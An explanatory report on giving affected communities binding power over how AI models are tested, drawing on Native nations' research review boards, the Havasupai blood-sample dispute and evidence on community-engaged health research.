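# Binding Community Authority over the Red-Teaming and Evaluation of AI Models

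## What would binding community authority over AI evaluation consist of?

Companies that build AI models test them before release, and they mostly choose the tests and judge the results themselves. Binding community authority is a proposal to give some of those decisions to the people a model affects. A group such as a hospital's patients or a Native nation's citizens would make decisions that the company must obey. Advisory participation is weaker, because the company asks for opinions but may ignore them. Binding authority has rarely been tried directly in AI, so much of the evidence comes from related fields, especially health research, where some Native nations run review boards that can refuse a study on their citizens.

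In a hypothetical case, a clinic run by a Native nation in the United States plans to offer its patients a chatbot that answers questions about symptoms, prescriptions and appointments. The chatbot runs on a general-purpose model, which has so many possible uses that its builder cannot list in advance everyone it will affect. The developer is the company that built the model and decides on its release. The deployer is the clinic, which uses the model in a particular service. The affected community is everyone who shares a stake in how the model behaves, including people who never use the chatbot, such as a grandmother whose grandson sorts her pills on its advice.

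Evaluation means any systematic test of what a model does. For the clinic, it might be a benchmark (a fixed set of questions with scored answers), a pharmacist's reading of a few hundred transcripts, or a study of what patients did after using the chatbot. In red-teaming, people or programs deliberately try to make a model behave harmfully, for instance by coaxing the chatbot into telling a diabetic patient to skip insulin, so that someone can find and fix the failure. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, draws on 26 interviews and three public red-teaming events and describes a four-step routine. Organisers gather a group of critical thinkers, give them access to the system, invite them to draw out undesirable behaviour, and analyse the evidence to correct the model and test later ones. Members of the public join at the third step, when the system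 already exists. Singh and colleagues see an imbalance of power in this, because the public can probe a finished product but cannot shape it during development.

### Who decides today

As of late 2026, the developer decides whether to release a model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a well-documented example. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose current version took effect in July, lists the capabilities that call for extra precautions, such as the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make a chemical or biological weapon. The company also publishes risk reports explaining why it believes a model's benefits justify its risks. On a web page updated on 2 December, Anthropic (2026) still describes the whole framework as voluntary. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* counts 11 other companies with similar frameworks and notes that laws in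 California, New York and the European Union have built on them.

Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust to guard the company's public mission. Since April, according to the policy's changelog, the Trust can request an external review of a risk report and must approve the reviewers, though the company still selects them. The policy's thresholds concern catastrophe: weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and runaway automation of research. A chatbot that gets a drug dose wrong would not cross any of these thresholds. Anthropic handles lesser harms through its usage policy and other work, which it also writes and runs itself.

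Developers also decide whether to hold back their models. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. Anthropic paused willingly, but in its own policy it argues for something closer to a requirement, describing the best long-run arrangement as one in which third parties determine whose safety arguments are adequate. Its examples of these third parties are regulators, standards bodies and auditors, and do not include patients.

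Governments test some models, mostly by agreement. In May the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind* reports that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. The centre's work on these models focuses on national security. By November it had a new name, no permanent leader and a budget about an eighth the size of its British counterpart's, and it had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report.

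A presidential order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), added a second channel. Developers may give the government access to a model with advanced hacking ability for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and one clause prevents the order from being read as a basis for mandatory licensing. The White House finalised the details in August but had not made them public when CBS News reported on the scheme in September (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency both sets the classified standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this arrangement because nobody outside can catch a mistake. European law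 is firmer in one respect. Singh and colleagues note that it obliges developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to disclose their adversarial testing.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims rest "entirely" on evaluations by companies or by vendors that companies select. This is an overstatement, because a federal centre is also testing unreleased models. But a centre that publishes nothing leaves the clinic with little to rely on except the developer's own claims.

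### Six separate powers

"Authority over evaluation" bundles together six powers that different people can hold.

| Power | What its holder settles at the clinic | Who usually settles it now |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to test | Whether anyone checks advice on kidney disease, or only general medical knowledge | The developer, plus whatever the clinic can afford to check |
| Designing the test | Which questions, in whose words, and what counts as a wrong answer | The developer, or researchers who write benchmarks |
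| Getting access to the model | Whether testers see only the finished chatbot, or also the model without its safeguards | The developer, by agreement |
| Interpreting the results | Whether 97 good answers in 100 are enough | The developer |
| Publishing the results | Whether patients and other clinics learn of them | Whoever ran the test, within any confidentiality terms |
| Allowing, conditioning or stopping use | Whether patients get the chatbot, and with what limits | The developer for release, the clinic for its own service |

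The seemingly technical choice of what to test can determine an evaluation's outcome. New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, covering race, ethnicity and sex. According to the National Academies' *Evaluation, Testing, and Oversight* (2025), the proceedings of a 2024 workshop, Alex Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology recalled that when advocates asked why the law left out disability, they were told that disability discrimination would be too hard to measure. A tool could therefore pass its audit while screening out disabled applicants. At the same workshop, Kenneth Holstein of Carnegie Mellon University observed that even projects that involve frontline workers and community members rarely let them help design the measures.

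Evaluators get different levels of access to a model. NIST reports that developers frequently give the federal centre versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what the underlying model can do. A clinic normally gets the released product. It may also want records of real conversations, but Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University told the workshop that evaluators of chatbots have too little data on real use.

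Interpreting a score includes deciding whether it is good enough. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes measurement, which assigns a number or category to something, from evaluation, which puts the result in context. It notes that benchmarks inform minimum standards but rarely define what performance would be "adequate" for a given purpose. Somebody has to decide whether three bad answers in a hundred is tolerable, and the decision may differ between questions about appointment times and questions about insulin.

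Suppose the nation's council, which runs the clinic, refuses the chatbot. It can already do that, as any customer can. This is the last power in the table, and the council may hold none of the others, so it bases its decision on scores the developer chose to publish from tests the developer chose to run. Patients can also still use the same model in an app on their phones, because the council controls only the model's deployment in the clinic, not its release.

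In the reverse case, the developer invites the clinic's nurses to write 300 test questions and promises to run them on every new version. The nurses have real power over what gets tested and how. But if the developer runs the questions in private and reports only that the model passed, the nurses cannot check the answers, dispute the pass mark or stop a release. A panel with full access and freedom to publish could embarrass the developer badly, which may matter a good deal, but it could not stop the chatbot from going to patients on Monday.

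Binding authority also includes the power to permit a system's use on certain conditions. The council might let the chatbot book appointments and explain labels, but require it to pass every question about doses to a pharmacist and require new tests whenever the developer updates the model. These conditions depend on the other powers, because without continuing access the council could not tell whether anyone was following them.

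### Where consultation ends

A community can hold any of the six powers as a right to decide or only as a chance to comment. The usual vocabulary for that difference comes from American city planning. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, Arnstein (1969) ranked eight kinds of participation by how much power citizens had over the result, with examples from federal programmes that dealt with urban renewal, poverty and poor neighbourhoods.

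On the two lowest rungs of Arnstein's ladder, manipulation and therapy, officials use meetings to win people's support or correct their attitudes. The next three rungs are informing, consultation and placation, which Arnstein calls tokenism. Here citizens may hear, speak and even sit on committees, but officials keep the right to decide. Citizen power begins at the sixth rung, partnership, where citizens can negotiate trade-offs with the people in charge. On the top two rungs, delegated power and citizen control, citizens hold most of the seats or run the programme outright.

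The community's role is still advisory at rung five, and shared control begins at rung six, partnership. In AI evaluation, a developer could call almost anything a partnership. The arrangement is binding when the developer cannot release the model without the community's agreement. If the developer can leave the negotiation and release it anyway, the community is still only advising.

Arnstein gives an example of consultation gone wrong. At a meeting in New Haven, Connecticut, officials presented a plan that residents had no part in drawing up, then asked for a show of hands for and against each component, such as a health clinic. An observer compared it to asking who favours motherhood. A chatbot developer could easily repeat the mistake by asking patients whether they would like a safe and helpful assistant, and would get the same sort of answer.

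Arnstein acknowledges that the ladder is a simplification, since real programmes might need 150 rungs and neither citizens nor officials form a single bloc. The ladder also has only one dimension. The nurses with their 300 questions are near the top for designing the test but near the bottom for releasing the model, so a claim that a community "has control" means little unless it specifies which powers the community controls.

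### Two meanings of a valid review

Advocates make two claims for community review, and the word "valid" can refer to either. One is about measurement validity, the degree to which a test measures what people say it measures. Suppose the developer reports that its model scores well on medical licensing questions, and the clinic concludes that the chatbot is safe for patients. Exam questions are complete and clearly worded, but patients may leave out important details, such as a drug they stopped taking last week. Schwartz and colleagues argue that evaluators need information from a broad range of stakeholders if their tests are to reflect such conditions. Their position paper on AI gives reasons to expect better tests but doesn't show that any particular test improved.

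The other claim concerns legitimacy, the right of a body to make a decision that others must accept. *AI backlash is brewing* (2026), from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, makes this claim. It separates procedural legitimacy, which fails when affected people have no meaningful influence on a decision, from structural legitimacy, which fails when a few actors control a powerful technology with little oversight. Its evidence on communities comes mainly from disputes over data centres, where residents often report that companies consulted them but did not listen. Applying that evidence to model testing is an inference, though a plausible one.

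Either kind of validity can exist without the other. An elected tribal health board might have every right to decide for the clinic but adopt a twenty-question test that misses most dosing errors. A university team with no ties to the nation might build an excellent test and still have no right to decide what risks the nation's patients should bear. If a study finds that patients catch errors engineers overlook, that is a reason to include patients among the testers, but not necessarily to give them a veto. A survey showing that people trust a community board has no bearing on whether the board's tests are accurate. Trust also differs from legitimacy, since people can trust a body that has no right to decide.

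Two of Arnstein's cases, both from city programmes, help separate the claim that a binding vote improves results from the claim that it gives citizens power. In Denver, planners assumed that residents who bought from overpriced local shops needed consumer education. Residents explained that the shopkeepers gave credit and cashed their welfare cheques, and the two sides agreed to set up credit institutions instead. Consultation alone improved the plan. Elsewhere, repeated surveys found that poor mothers most wanted small playgrounds. Arnstein suspected that they were asking for what they thought they could get, and would have answered differently had they known that free health insurance was a possibility. If so, the surveys had poor measurement validity, and the remedy was to give the mothers fuller information. Neither case shows that citizens needed a binding vote to improve the result,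 and Arnstein's own argument for that vote was about power.

The two claims overlap when someone has to rank the risks. At the National Academies workshop, Hanna Wallach of Microsoft Research described a method that multiplies the probability of an event by how undesirable it is. Suppose the chatbot misses a warning symptom in one conversation in 1,000 and reveals one patient's condition to another in one in 10,000 (both figures are invented). If the developer counts the two harms as equally bad, the missed symptom ranks ten times higher. In a small town where everyone knows everyone, patients might count the leak as twenty times worse, and then the leak ranks twice as high. More testing would give better estimates of the two frequencies, but the factor of twenty is a judgement, and whether the developer, the clinic or the patients should make it is a question of legitimacy.

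## How do tribal review boards exercise binding authority over research?

Some Native nations already decide which research risks their citizens should bear. Their tribal review boards, which work under the authority of a nation or a tribal organisation, can require changes to a study or reject it. Applying their experience to AI is an inference.

### What an ordinary review board leaves out

American universities and hospitals that study people normally use an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that must approve research on human subjects before it starts. IRBs work under a federal regulation called the Common Rule, which applies to research that federal agencies carry out, pay for or otherwise regulate. The US Department of Health and Human Services' *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) defines a human subject as a living individual whom a researcher studies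 through direct contact or through identifiable information or samples. The IRB weighs the risks to the subject against the likely benefits and checks that the subject can give informed consent.

Suppose 50 members of a tribe of 600 give blood, and a paper then reports that the tribe has an unusually high rate of schizophrenia. The finding describes all 600 members, and an employer who reads it will not distinguish the donors from the rest. Individual consent cannot prevent this group harm, because only the 50 donors had a chance to refuse.

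The federal approval criteria, as reprinted by Heidelberg University, narrow the IRB's review further. An IRB should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained, such as effects on public policy. *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm*, by the federal advisory committee SACHRP, recommends that IRBs look for risks to living people outside the study and try to reduce them. That might protect a donor's sister, whose genes the study partly reveals. But the recommendation still treats harm as something that happens to individuals, so it does not easily cover damage to a nation's reputation or to its account of its own origins.

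### The Havasupai blood samples

Both kinds of gap appear in the dispute between Arizona State University and the Havasupai, a small nation at the bottom of the Grand Canyon. Much of the detail comes from the Arizona Court of Appeals' decision in *Havasupai Tribe of the Havasupai Reservation v. Arizona Board of Regents* (2008). In 1989 a member of the tribe asked John Martin, an anthropologist who had worked there since 1963, to look into an apparent epidemic of diabetes. Martin brought in a geneticist, Therese Markow, who also wanted to study schizophrenia. Martin thought the Havasupai would probably not be interested in that, but Markow almost immediately prepared a grant application to study it.

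*Wheels of Justice Grind Slowly for Havasupai Tribe* (Burger, 2009) reports that the researchers met the tribal council several times at the start and won its approval for a diabetes study, allegedly without mentioning any other purpose. Blood collection began in 1990. By late 1991 Markow had reported that the tribe's members varied too little genetically for genes to explain who got diabetes.

Researchers at Arizona State and elsewhere kept using the blood for papers on schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration from Asia, which contradicts the Havasupai belief that their people originated in the canyon. In 2003 the university and the tribe agreed on an investigation, which traced 23 publications to the samples, 15 of them unrelated to diabetes (Kabata, 2024, *Indigenous Peoples’ human genomic sovereignty*).

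It is still disputed whether the donors consented to any of this. The form covered studies of "the causes of behavioral/medical disorders". The geneticist responsible for the research has said she had permission for wider genetic studies, according to a New York Times report in Turtle Talk's *NYTs Article on Havasupai Settlement* (2010). Research on schizophrenia arguably fits the form's wording, but research on migration across the Bering Strait does not. Many donors spoke little or no English, and according to Stanford Law School's *The Havasupai Case and How to Make Consent Forms Better*, they took part because they hoped for a cure for diabetes.

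*Designing Inclusive HPV Cancer Vaccines and Increasing Uptake among Native Americans*, a medical review article, reports that the university's IRB approved both the diabetes and the schizophrenia studies. If so, the schizophrenia research passed the usual ethics review without the tribe's knowledge.

The Havasupai found out in 2003, after a member, Carletta Tilousi, attended a graduate student's dissertation defence and asked how the student had obtained the donors' permission. In May the tribe banished the university's professors and employees from the reservation. This was a clear exercise of binding authority, but it came too late to have much effect, because the blood was already in laboratories elsewhere and the papers had been published.

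Sources disagree on how many people gave blood. The Court of Appeals put the number at more than 200 between 1990 and 1992. Kabata counts about 100 donors in June 1990 and about 130 between 1991 and 1994, a similar total. The medical review article and *Developing Successful Collaborative Research Partnerships with AI/AN Communities* both give about 400. The joint statement by the Havasupai Tribe and Arizona Board of Regents (2010) mentions only "hundreds" of samples. The tribe had about 650 registered members in 2010, so the low count would be nearly a third of the tribe and the high count nearly two-thirds. Some of the gap may come from counting samples instead of people. "More than 200 people" is the safest figure because it is consistent with all the other estimates.

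The litigation lasted about six years, though accounts of its length differ too. Individual members sued on 26 February 2004, the tribe sued on 12 March, and the parties settled in April 2010. Bloomberg Law's *Settlement Agreement Ends 20-Year Case Over Disputed Use of Tribal Blood Samples* (2010) seems to count from the first blood draws.

Procedural disputes took up much of that time. A trial judge dismissed both cases because the plaintiffs' letters to the state had not given facts to support their demands of $50 million for the tribe and $10 million for the individuals. The Court of Appeals revived the cases in 2008 without ruling on consent. Under the settlement, the university's governing board apologised, paid $700,000 to 41 members, returned the blood and promised to work with the tribe on health, education and economic development. No court decided whether the later studies were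 lawful. Mello and Wolf (2010), in *The Havasupai Indian Tribe Case*, noted that the settlement left open what researchers must do about consent for stored samples.

A similar case in Canada suggests that better consent forms would not have been enough. In 1985 a researcher at the University of British Columbia collected 833 vials of blood from the Nuu-chah-nulth to study arthritis. Kabata reports that the leaders and every donor signed consent forms limited to that disease. The researcher later took the blood to Utah and then to Oxford, where other scientists used it to study viruses and population genetics. The Nuu-chah-nulth learned of this in 2000 and afterwards created their own research ethics committee.

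Leaders in both nations had approved a study only at the beginning, based on what the researchers told them. They had no further say when the topic changed, the samples moved or someone wrote a paper.

### Where the authority comes from

A tribal board's power to refuse research comes from the tribe's sovereignty. Federally recognised tribes deal with the United States as governments and can regulate what happens on their land. Around Him, Aguilar and colleagues point out in *Tribal IRBs* that every tribal government can therefore oversee research, even if it has never created a board to do so.

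Many nations have written this power into research codes. The Navajo code, as published by the Navajo Nation Human Research Review Board, aims to keep everyone in the nation's territory free from research that is "unreasonably harmful, intrusive, ill-conceived, or otherwise offensive". This test is much broader than risk to a research subject. The Tohono O’odham Nation in Arizona requires a permit for all research in its jurisdiction, whether or not it involves people, and enforces the rule with civil penalties.

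A clause in the Common Rule leaves these laws in force, provided that they give human subjects additional protection and the tribe's official governing body has passed them. A nation can therefore add protections to the federal minimum but cannot lower it. Diné College's *IRB Procedures Manual* (2025) cites the clause when it applies Navajo law to research at the college, which is on the Navajo Nation.

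Another clause covers multi-site studies. Since January 2020, American institutions that collaborate on federally supported research have had to rely on one IRB for the whole project, which may be far from the reservation. As HHS sets it out, the rule makes an exception where law, including tribal law, requires more than one review. A nation whose code requires its own board's approval can therefore keep that requirement, while a nation that has a respected board but no such law has a weaker claim to a separate review.

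Under a policy that NIH (2025), the federal medical research agency, adopted for its own scientists, a tribal IRB's review can be binding or advisory. If tribal law triggers the exception and the tribe asks for review by its own IRB, the NIH scientist must get that IRB's approval before starting. Otherwise, NIH's IRB treats the tribal IRB's findings as information about "local context" and is not bound by them. In either case, the tribe's government can still require its own written approval, and NIH's IRB will not approve the research without it.

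The policy also covers the kind of reuse that the Havasupai complained of. It applies to any new study of samples from tribal land, whatever the study's aim, even if the samples no longer identify anyone. However, if a tribe withdraws its approval halfway through, NIH's IRB may stop the research but does not have to. The policy also binds only NIH's in-house scientists, so it would not have covered a team at Arizona State.

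### The Navajo board's twelve phases

The Navajo Nation created its Human Research Review Board in March 1996, seven years before the Havasupai learned how researchers had used their blood. Becenti-Pigman's *Message from Chair* describes the board as an independent tribal IRB that exercises the nation's sovereign right to control all research within its boundaries. The board also serves as the IRB for the Navajo Area of the Indian Health Service, the federal agency that provides health care to members of recognised tribes, so it applies both tribal and federal rules.

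The Navajo Nation Human Research Review Board's *Procedural Guidelines for Principal Investigators* set out a twelve-phase procedure. Suppose a university team wants to survey families about asthma at two Navajo schools. The team begins with a letter of intent and a short abstract, which must list the expected benefits to the participants, the Navajo Nation and the lead researcher personally.

In Phase I the team visits the local chapters (the nation's smallest units of government), the school boards and any health boards concerned, and asks them for resolutions approving the study. In Phase II it finds one or two tribal programmes to work with, gets a letter of support from their administrators and division director, and promises to share its analysis with them. A no vote from a chapter or school board jeopardizes the study before it reaches the review board.

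In Phase III, health department staff check that the application is complete. Board members then have two weeks to read it. In Phase IV, the lead researcher has ten minutes to present the study and answers questions, and the board deliberates in private. It can approve the study, refuse it, or send it to an outside expert and have the researcher come back. Becenti-Pigman, White and colleagues write in *Processes, and Protocol the Navajo Nation Human Research Review Board* that the Navajo Nation has given the board authority to "approve or deny" research involving its members.

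Phase V is the fieldwork, and the board can still say no at several points. The research permit lasts one year, and the team must apply to renew it 60 days before it expires and submit progress reports every quarter. To add a third school or questions about parents' drinking, the team must submit an amendment to the board. It also needs approval to present the work at a conference, and the board recommends that it wait a year and present the same information locally first. Under these rules, a switch from studying diabetes to studying schizophrenia would have needed a new vote.

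In Phase VI the team analyses its data and presents preliminary findings to the board. Phase VII is a work session with the partner programme and health staff, whose interpretations can change the report. If the survey finds more asthma in homes with wood stoves, for instance, someone at the session might point out that those homes are also the farthest from a clinic. Phase VIII produces the final report and a plan for telling communities the results, and the board must approve both.

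In Phase IX the team hands its data to a Navajo programme chosen by the lead researcher and the board. Phase X, which is optional, covers journal articles. Board members have a month to read a manuscript and send comments, and then they vote on the revised version, which needs five approvals, not counting the chair's. In Phase XI the team returns to the chapters and schools that backed the study and presents its findings. In Phase XII the data goes into the Navajo Nation Data Resource Center.

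The board can therefore refuse a protocol, an amendment, a renewal, a conference abstract, a final report or an article. Its authority is probably strongest before and during fieldwork, when the team still needs the permit. A researcher who has finished the fieldwork could in principle submit an article to a journal without approval, but doing so could jeopardize any future work on Navajo land.

The Navajo Nation also refuses some kinds of research entirely. The University of Arizona's *Navajo Nation Key Research Requirements*, an undated summary, lists a strict ban on human genome testing. The stated reason is that Changing Woman created the Navajo, so they already know where they came from. An ordinary IRB would have no obvious way to weigh that reason.

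### Southcentral Foundation's second review

Southcentral Foundation in Anchorage divides research review between two bodies. The foundation is a health care organisation that Alaska Native people own and run, and in 1998 it took over local primary care from the Indian Health Service. Hiratsuka, Beans and colleagues (2017), who all work there, describe its review process in *Self-Determination in Health Research*.

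The Alaska Area IRB, a federal board of the Indian Health Service, decides whether a study protects its individual subjects, while Southcentral decides whether it is good for the community. The federal board approves research on Southcentral's patients only on condition that Southcentral approves it too.

Before writing a protocol, researchers send Southcentral a one-page concept. Reviewers ask whether the idea fits the community's health priorities, and staff try to adjust it if it doesn't. A researcher who refuses to adjust it cannot go ahead. After the federal board approves the full proposal, Southcentral reviews it too, including the recruitment posters and data analysis plan. Staff screen each submission, and then it goes to twelve leaders of the health system, a committee of four directors and the full board of seven.

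The reviewers weigh factors that the Common Rule does not ask an IRB to consider. They treat people's time as limited and try to prevent researchers from studying the same community too often for too little benefit. They ask whether a finding could stigmatise Alaska Native people, and whether pulling medical records for a study would take analysts away from work on patient care. A project has to be worthwhile to both the community and the scientists.

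Researchers who pass review must sign a contract. Data and biological samples belong to Southcentral and go back to it when the research ends, unless the two sides agree otherwise. Researchers need approval for any significant change to the plan and for conference abstracts and articles. The board of directors makes the final decision on articles.

Southcentral reviewed 138 submissions in 2016, but that figure does not show how often the foundation refused anything. One study it approved looked at whether genetic tests could help Alaska Native people choose a treatment to quit smoking. Southcentral's board accepted the concept in 2012, and a committee of its directors accepted the full proposal in 2013. The Navajo ban would presumably have ruled out a similar study that sequenced people's DNA, so two communities with binding authority can reach opposite decisions about the same kind of science.

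Hiratsuka and colleagues see an advantage in separating the two reviews. A tribal IRB usually has to follow federal regulations as well as tribal policy, while a separate community committee can leave the regulations to someone else and concentrate on what the community cares about. The drawback is an extra round of paperwork for every study.

### Councils, colleges and shared boards

Around Him and colleagues found 50 bodies overseeing research with Native communities as of April 2019 and sorted them into four types.

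Some tribal review bodies act for a whole nation or reservation. The Fort Peck board in Montana serves the Assiniboine and Sioux tribes, who share a reservation. The Confederated Tribes of the Coos, Lower Umpqua and Siuslaw Indians in Oregon rely on their tribal council, rather than a specialised board, to apply their research code. Tribal colleges have boards that review research involving their own students and staff, although the one at Sitting Bull College also acts for the Standing Rock Sioux Tribe. Other boards belong to a health organisation, a tribal department or a group of nations. The Southwest Tribal IRB, for instance, provides additional review for tribes in New Mexico, Colorado and Texas. The Indian Health Service runs regional boards that can act for nations without their own. These boards typically require proof that a nation's council agrees before they approve a study for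 it.

A board's name does not reliably indicate its powers. Some bodies that call themselves IRBs have no federal registration, and a researcher with a tribal college's approval may wrongly believe that the nation has approved the study. One project may need permission from all four types. At the time there were 573 federally recognised tribes, so most had no board of their own. Their councils could still refuse research, but without a standing procedure they may have had to start from scratch with each proposal.

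The boards also differ in what they cover. Several review all research on their nations' land, including work on housing, wildlife and history. The Turtle Mountain Band of Chippewa Indians in North Dakota claims jurisdiction over all data collection on its land, whether or not anyone calls it research. Tribal citizens who live elsewhere are harder to protect, because a nation's laws are difficult to enforce beyond its land.

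### From research to AI evaluation

The boards hold some version of all six powers over AI evaluation, but several of them would work differently for a model.

| Power over AI evaluation | What tribal boards do | What changes with a model |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to test | Southcentral can reject a study at the concept stage | A board that only reviews proposals cannot make a developer run a test it never proposed |
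| Designing the test | Boards review the full protocol, and the Navajo board votes on amendments | Developers do not need a community's approval for their test plans |
| Getting access to the model | Boards control researchers' access to people, records and samples | The developer controls what testers can reach |
| Interpreting the results | The Navajo work session can change a report, and the board approves the final version | A community would need the model's actual answers as well as the scores |
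| Publishing the results | Boards can hold back an article | A community would often want the reverse, the power to make a developer publish |
| Allowing, conditioning or stopping use | The Navajo board issues one-year permits with conditions | A clinic can do this for its own service, but no community issues permits for a model's release |

The most important difference is access. A diabetes researcher who wants to study the Havasupai needs their participation, which gives the nation bargaining power. But a developer can build and test a general-purpose model without ever approaching the nation whose clinic will use it.

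Blocking a model's release would also affect more people than refusing a local study. If the Navajo board turns down the asthma survey, the team can study families in Phoenix, and nobody in Phoenix loses anything. If one community could stop the release of a general-purpose model, it would be deciding for every other community, including those that wanted the model. A nation's sovereignty over its own land and citizens is a good reason to let it control research there, but it does not obviously justify control over a product that millions of other people use.

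The legal basis for tribal review carries over only partly to AI evaluation. The Common Rule counts testing and evaluation as research only when their purpose is to produce generalisable knowledge. A company that tests a chatbot to decide whether to sell it may have no such purpose. Its tests may also involve no human subjects if engineers just type in questions and score the answers. The rule may not apply at all if the work has no federal support or regulation.

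Tribal law could reach further. The University of Wisconsin–Madison advises its researchers that each tribe may define research for itself. Under a code as broad as Turtle Mountain's, a developer would probably need the nation's permission to collect patients' conversations at a tribal clinic to evaluate its chatbot. This is an interpretation of the code's scope, and no AI case supports it. The requirement would cover only what the developer did at the clinic, not the tests it ran at its own offices.

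Southcentral's contract may be easier to copy, because a clinic could put similar terms into a purchase agreement. The developer would have to report changes to the model and get them approved, leave patients' data with the clinic, and let the clinic see any results before publication. But a developer can refuse those terms, and one small clinic is a minor customer. Southcentral can insist on its contract because researchers cannot study its patients without signing.

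## Does community control make research better or worse?

Southcentral Foundation and the Navajo Nation can make researchers accept their terms, but it is harder to tell whether this improves the research. Most of the large reviews assess whether a programme made people healthier. For AI evaluation, it matters more whether researchers studied the right things and measured them accurately, and there is less evidence on that. All the evidence in this section comes from outside AI, mostly from health research.

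### Health programmes that involve the community

The largest set of data comes from *The effectiveness of community engagement in public health interventions for disadvantaged groups* (O’Mara-Eves, Brunton and colleagues, 2015), which pooled 131 controlled studies, 113 of them American, on subjects such as smoking, breastfeeding and diet. Each study compared a programme that involved community members with a control group that had little or no such involvement.

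To combine a study of cigarettes with a study of vegetables, researchers need a common unit. They use *d*, the standardised mean difference:

$$d = \frac{\text{average of programme group} - \text{average of control group}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread around the average. Suppose adults in a town eat three portions of fruit and vegetables a day on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5. A programme that raised the average to three and a half portions would have a *d* of 0.33. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person in that programme would eat more fruit and vegetables than about 63% of the control group, compared with 50% if the programme had no effect.

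O’Mara-Eves and colleagues found an effect size (*d*) of 0.33 for health behaviour and 0.16 for outcomes such as weight and cholesterol. The gains may not last. In the twenty studies that measured behaviour again later, the average effect was 0.09, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) from −0.23 to 0.34. Results varied too much across these studies for the average to be very informative.

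Programmes that involve the community therefore seem to do some good, at least at first, but the involvement may not be the cause. Many of the control groups got their usual care, a place on a waiting list or nothing at all. An exercise class will probably do more good than no class, whether or not neighbours helped to design it.

Only 13 of the 131 studies kept everything the same except the community's part. Their average effect on behaviour was 0.34, almost identical to the average for the rest, which is some evidence that involvement helps in its own right. But in the examples O'Mara-Eves and colleagues give, the groups differed in who delivered the programme. In one study, peers taught healty eating to one group and non-peers taught it to another from the same materials. That tests whether people listen more to someone like themselves, but not whether a programme improves when the community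 decides what to teach.

The review also sorted the programmes by what community members did in them.

| Community's part in the programme | Average *d* for health behaviour | 95% confidence interval | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identified the health need and organised around it | 0.31 | 0.14 to 0.48 | 17 |
| Collaborated on the design | 0.32 | 0.13 to 0.51 | 16 |
| Gave views on the design when consulted | 0.25 | 0.12 to 0.38 | 27 |
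| Delivered the programme | 0.47 | 0.34 to 0.60 | 38 |
| Other, including little involvement of any kind | 0.17 | −0.07 to 0.42 | 7 |

The largest effect was in programmes that community members delivered, often without having helped to design them, rather than in the first row, where communities had the most control. Those studies were much smaller, averaging about 310 people against 1,067 where the community identified the need, and probably involved more one-to-one contact, which might explain the larger effect. Even if all five types worked equally well, chance would produce differences this large about one time in ten. The reviewers concluded that they could not tell which type works best.

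### Participation scores and missing experiments

Community-based participatory research (CBPR) gives communities some control because their members share decisions with researchers, from the choice of question to the use of results. Viswanathan and colleagues reviewed CBPR in 2004 for the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. According to Hearod, Wetherill and colleagues (2019), in *Community-Based Participatory Intervention Research with American Indian Communities*, the review linked CBPR to better research quality and found that communities became more capable of doing research. It found too little evidence to say whether CBPR improved health or saved money.

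Hearod and colleagues reviewed 42 community-based participatory research studies with American Indian communities. About three-quarters had approval from a tribal board, an Indian Health Service board or a similar body. Two assistants scored each article on 25 questions about participation, such as whether the partners had agreed on who owned the data. The reviewers could not link higher participation scores to better health.

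This result is weak evidence against community control. The average score was 2.7 out of 3, so most studies scored about the same, and nearly all of them reported something positive. Five reported more screening for disease, but none reported less disease. A low score could also just mean that the article was short, since the assistants gave the lowest mark whenever an article had too little information to judge.

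Only two of the 42 studies were experiments, and community control may be part of the reason. Hearod and colleagues give the example of a small tribal community where many people have high blood pressure. A standard trial would give a drug to half of them and withhold it from the rest, and the community's leaders would probably refuse to allow it. Such refusals could make research worse, because randomised trials are usually the best way to find out whether a treatment works.

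Some communities have found a way to take part in trials without denying anyone the programme. Woodbury, Ketchum and colleagues (2019), in *Health-Related Participatory Research in American Indian and Alaska Native Communities*, reviewed 178 articles, 12 of which described experimental trials. They mention communities that used a stepped-wedge design, in which every group gets the programme but at a different time. When the researchers pick the order at random, the groups still waiting serve as the comparison.

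### Who gives the final approval

The closest thing to a numerical test of binding approval is a survey that asked 200 lead investigators how their federally funded research projects worked. In *Enhancing stewardship of community-engaged research through governance*, Oetzel, Villegas and colleagues (2015) compared the projects by who had approved them on the community's behalf. Projects with the most formal approval were approved by a tribal government, a health board or a public health office. Others were approved by agency staff or an advisory board, or by an individual or no one.

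Projects with formal approval gave communities much more control over resources, with odds at least 4.8 times as high. The other projects were far less likely to have an agreement about who approves publications, with an odds ratio of 0.14 or lower. As a hypothetical example, if 70% of the formally approved projects had such an agreement, at most about 25% of the others would.

Formal approval therefore seems to come with real power over money, data and publication. But a tribal government that insists on approving research will probably insist on a data agreement too, so the link is not very surprising. We also can't infer from it whether the findings were accurate.

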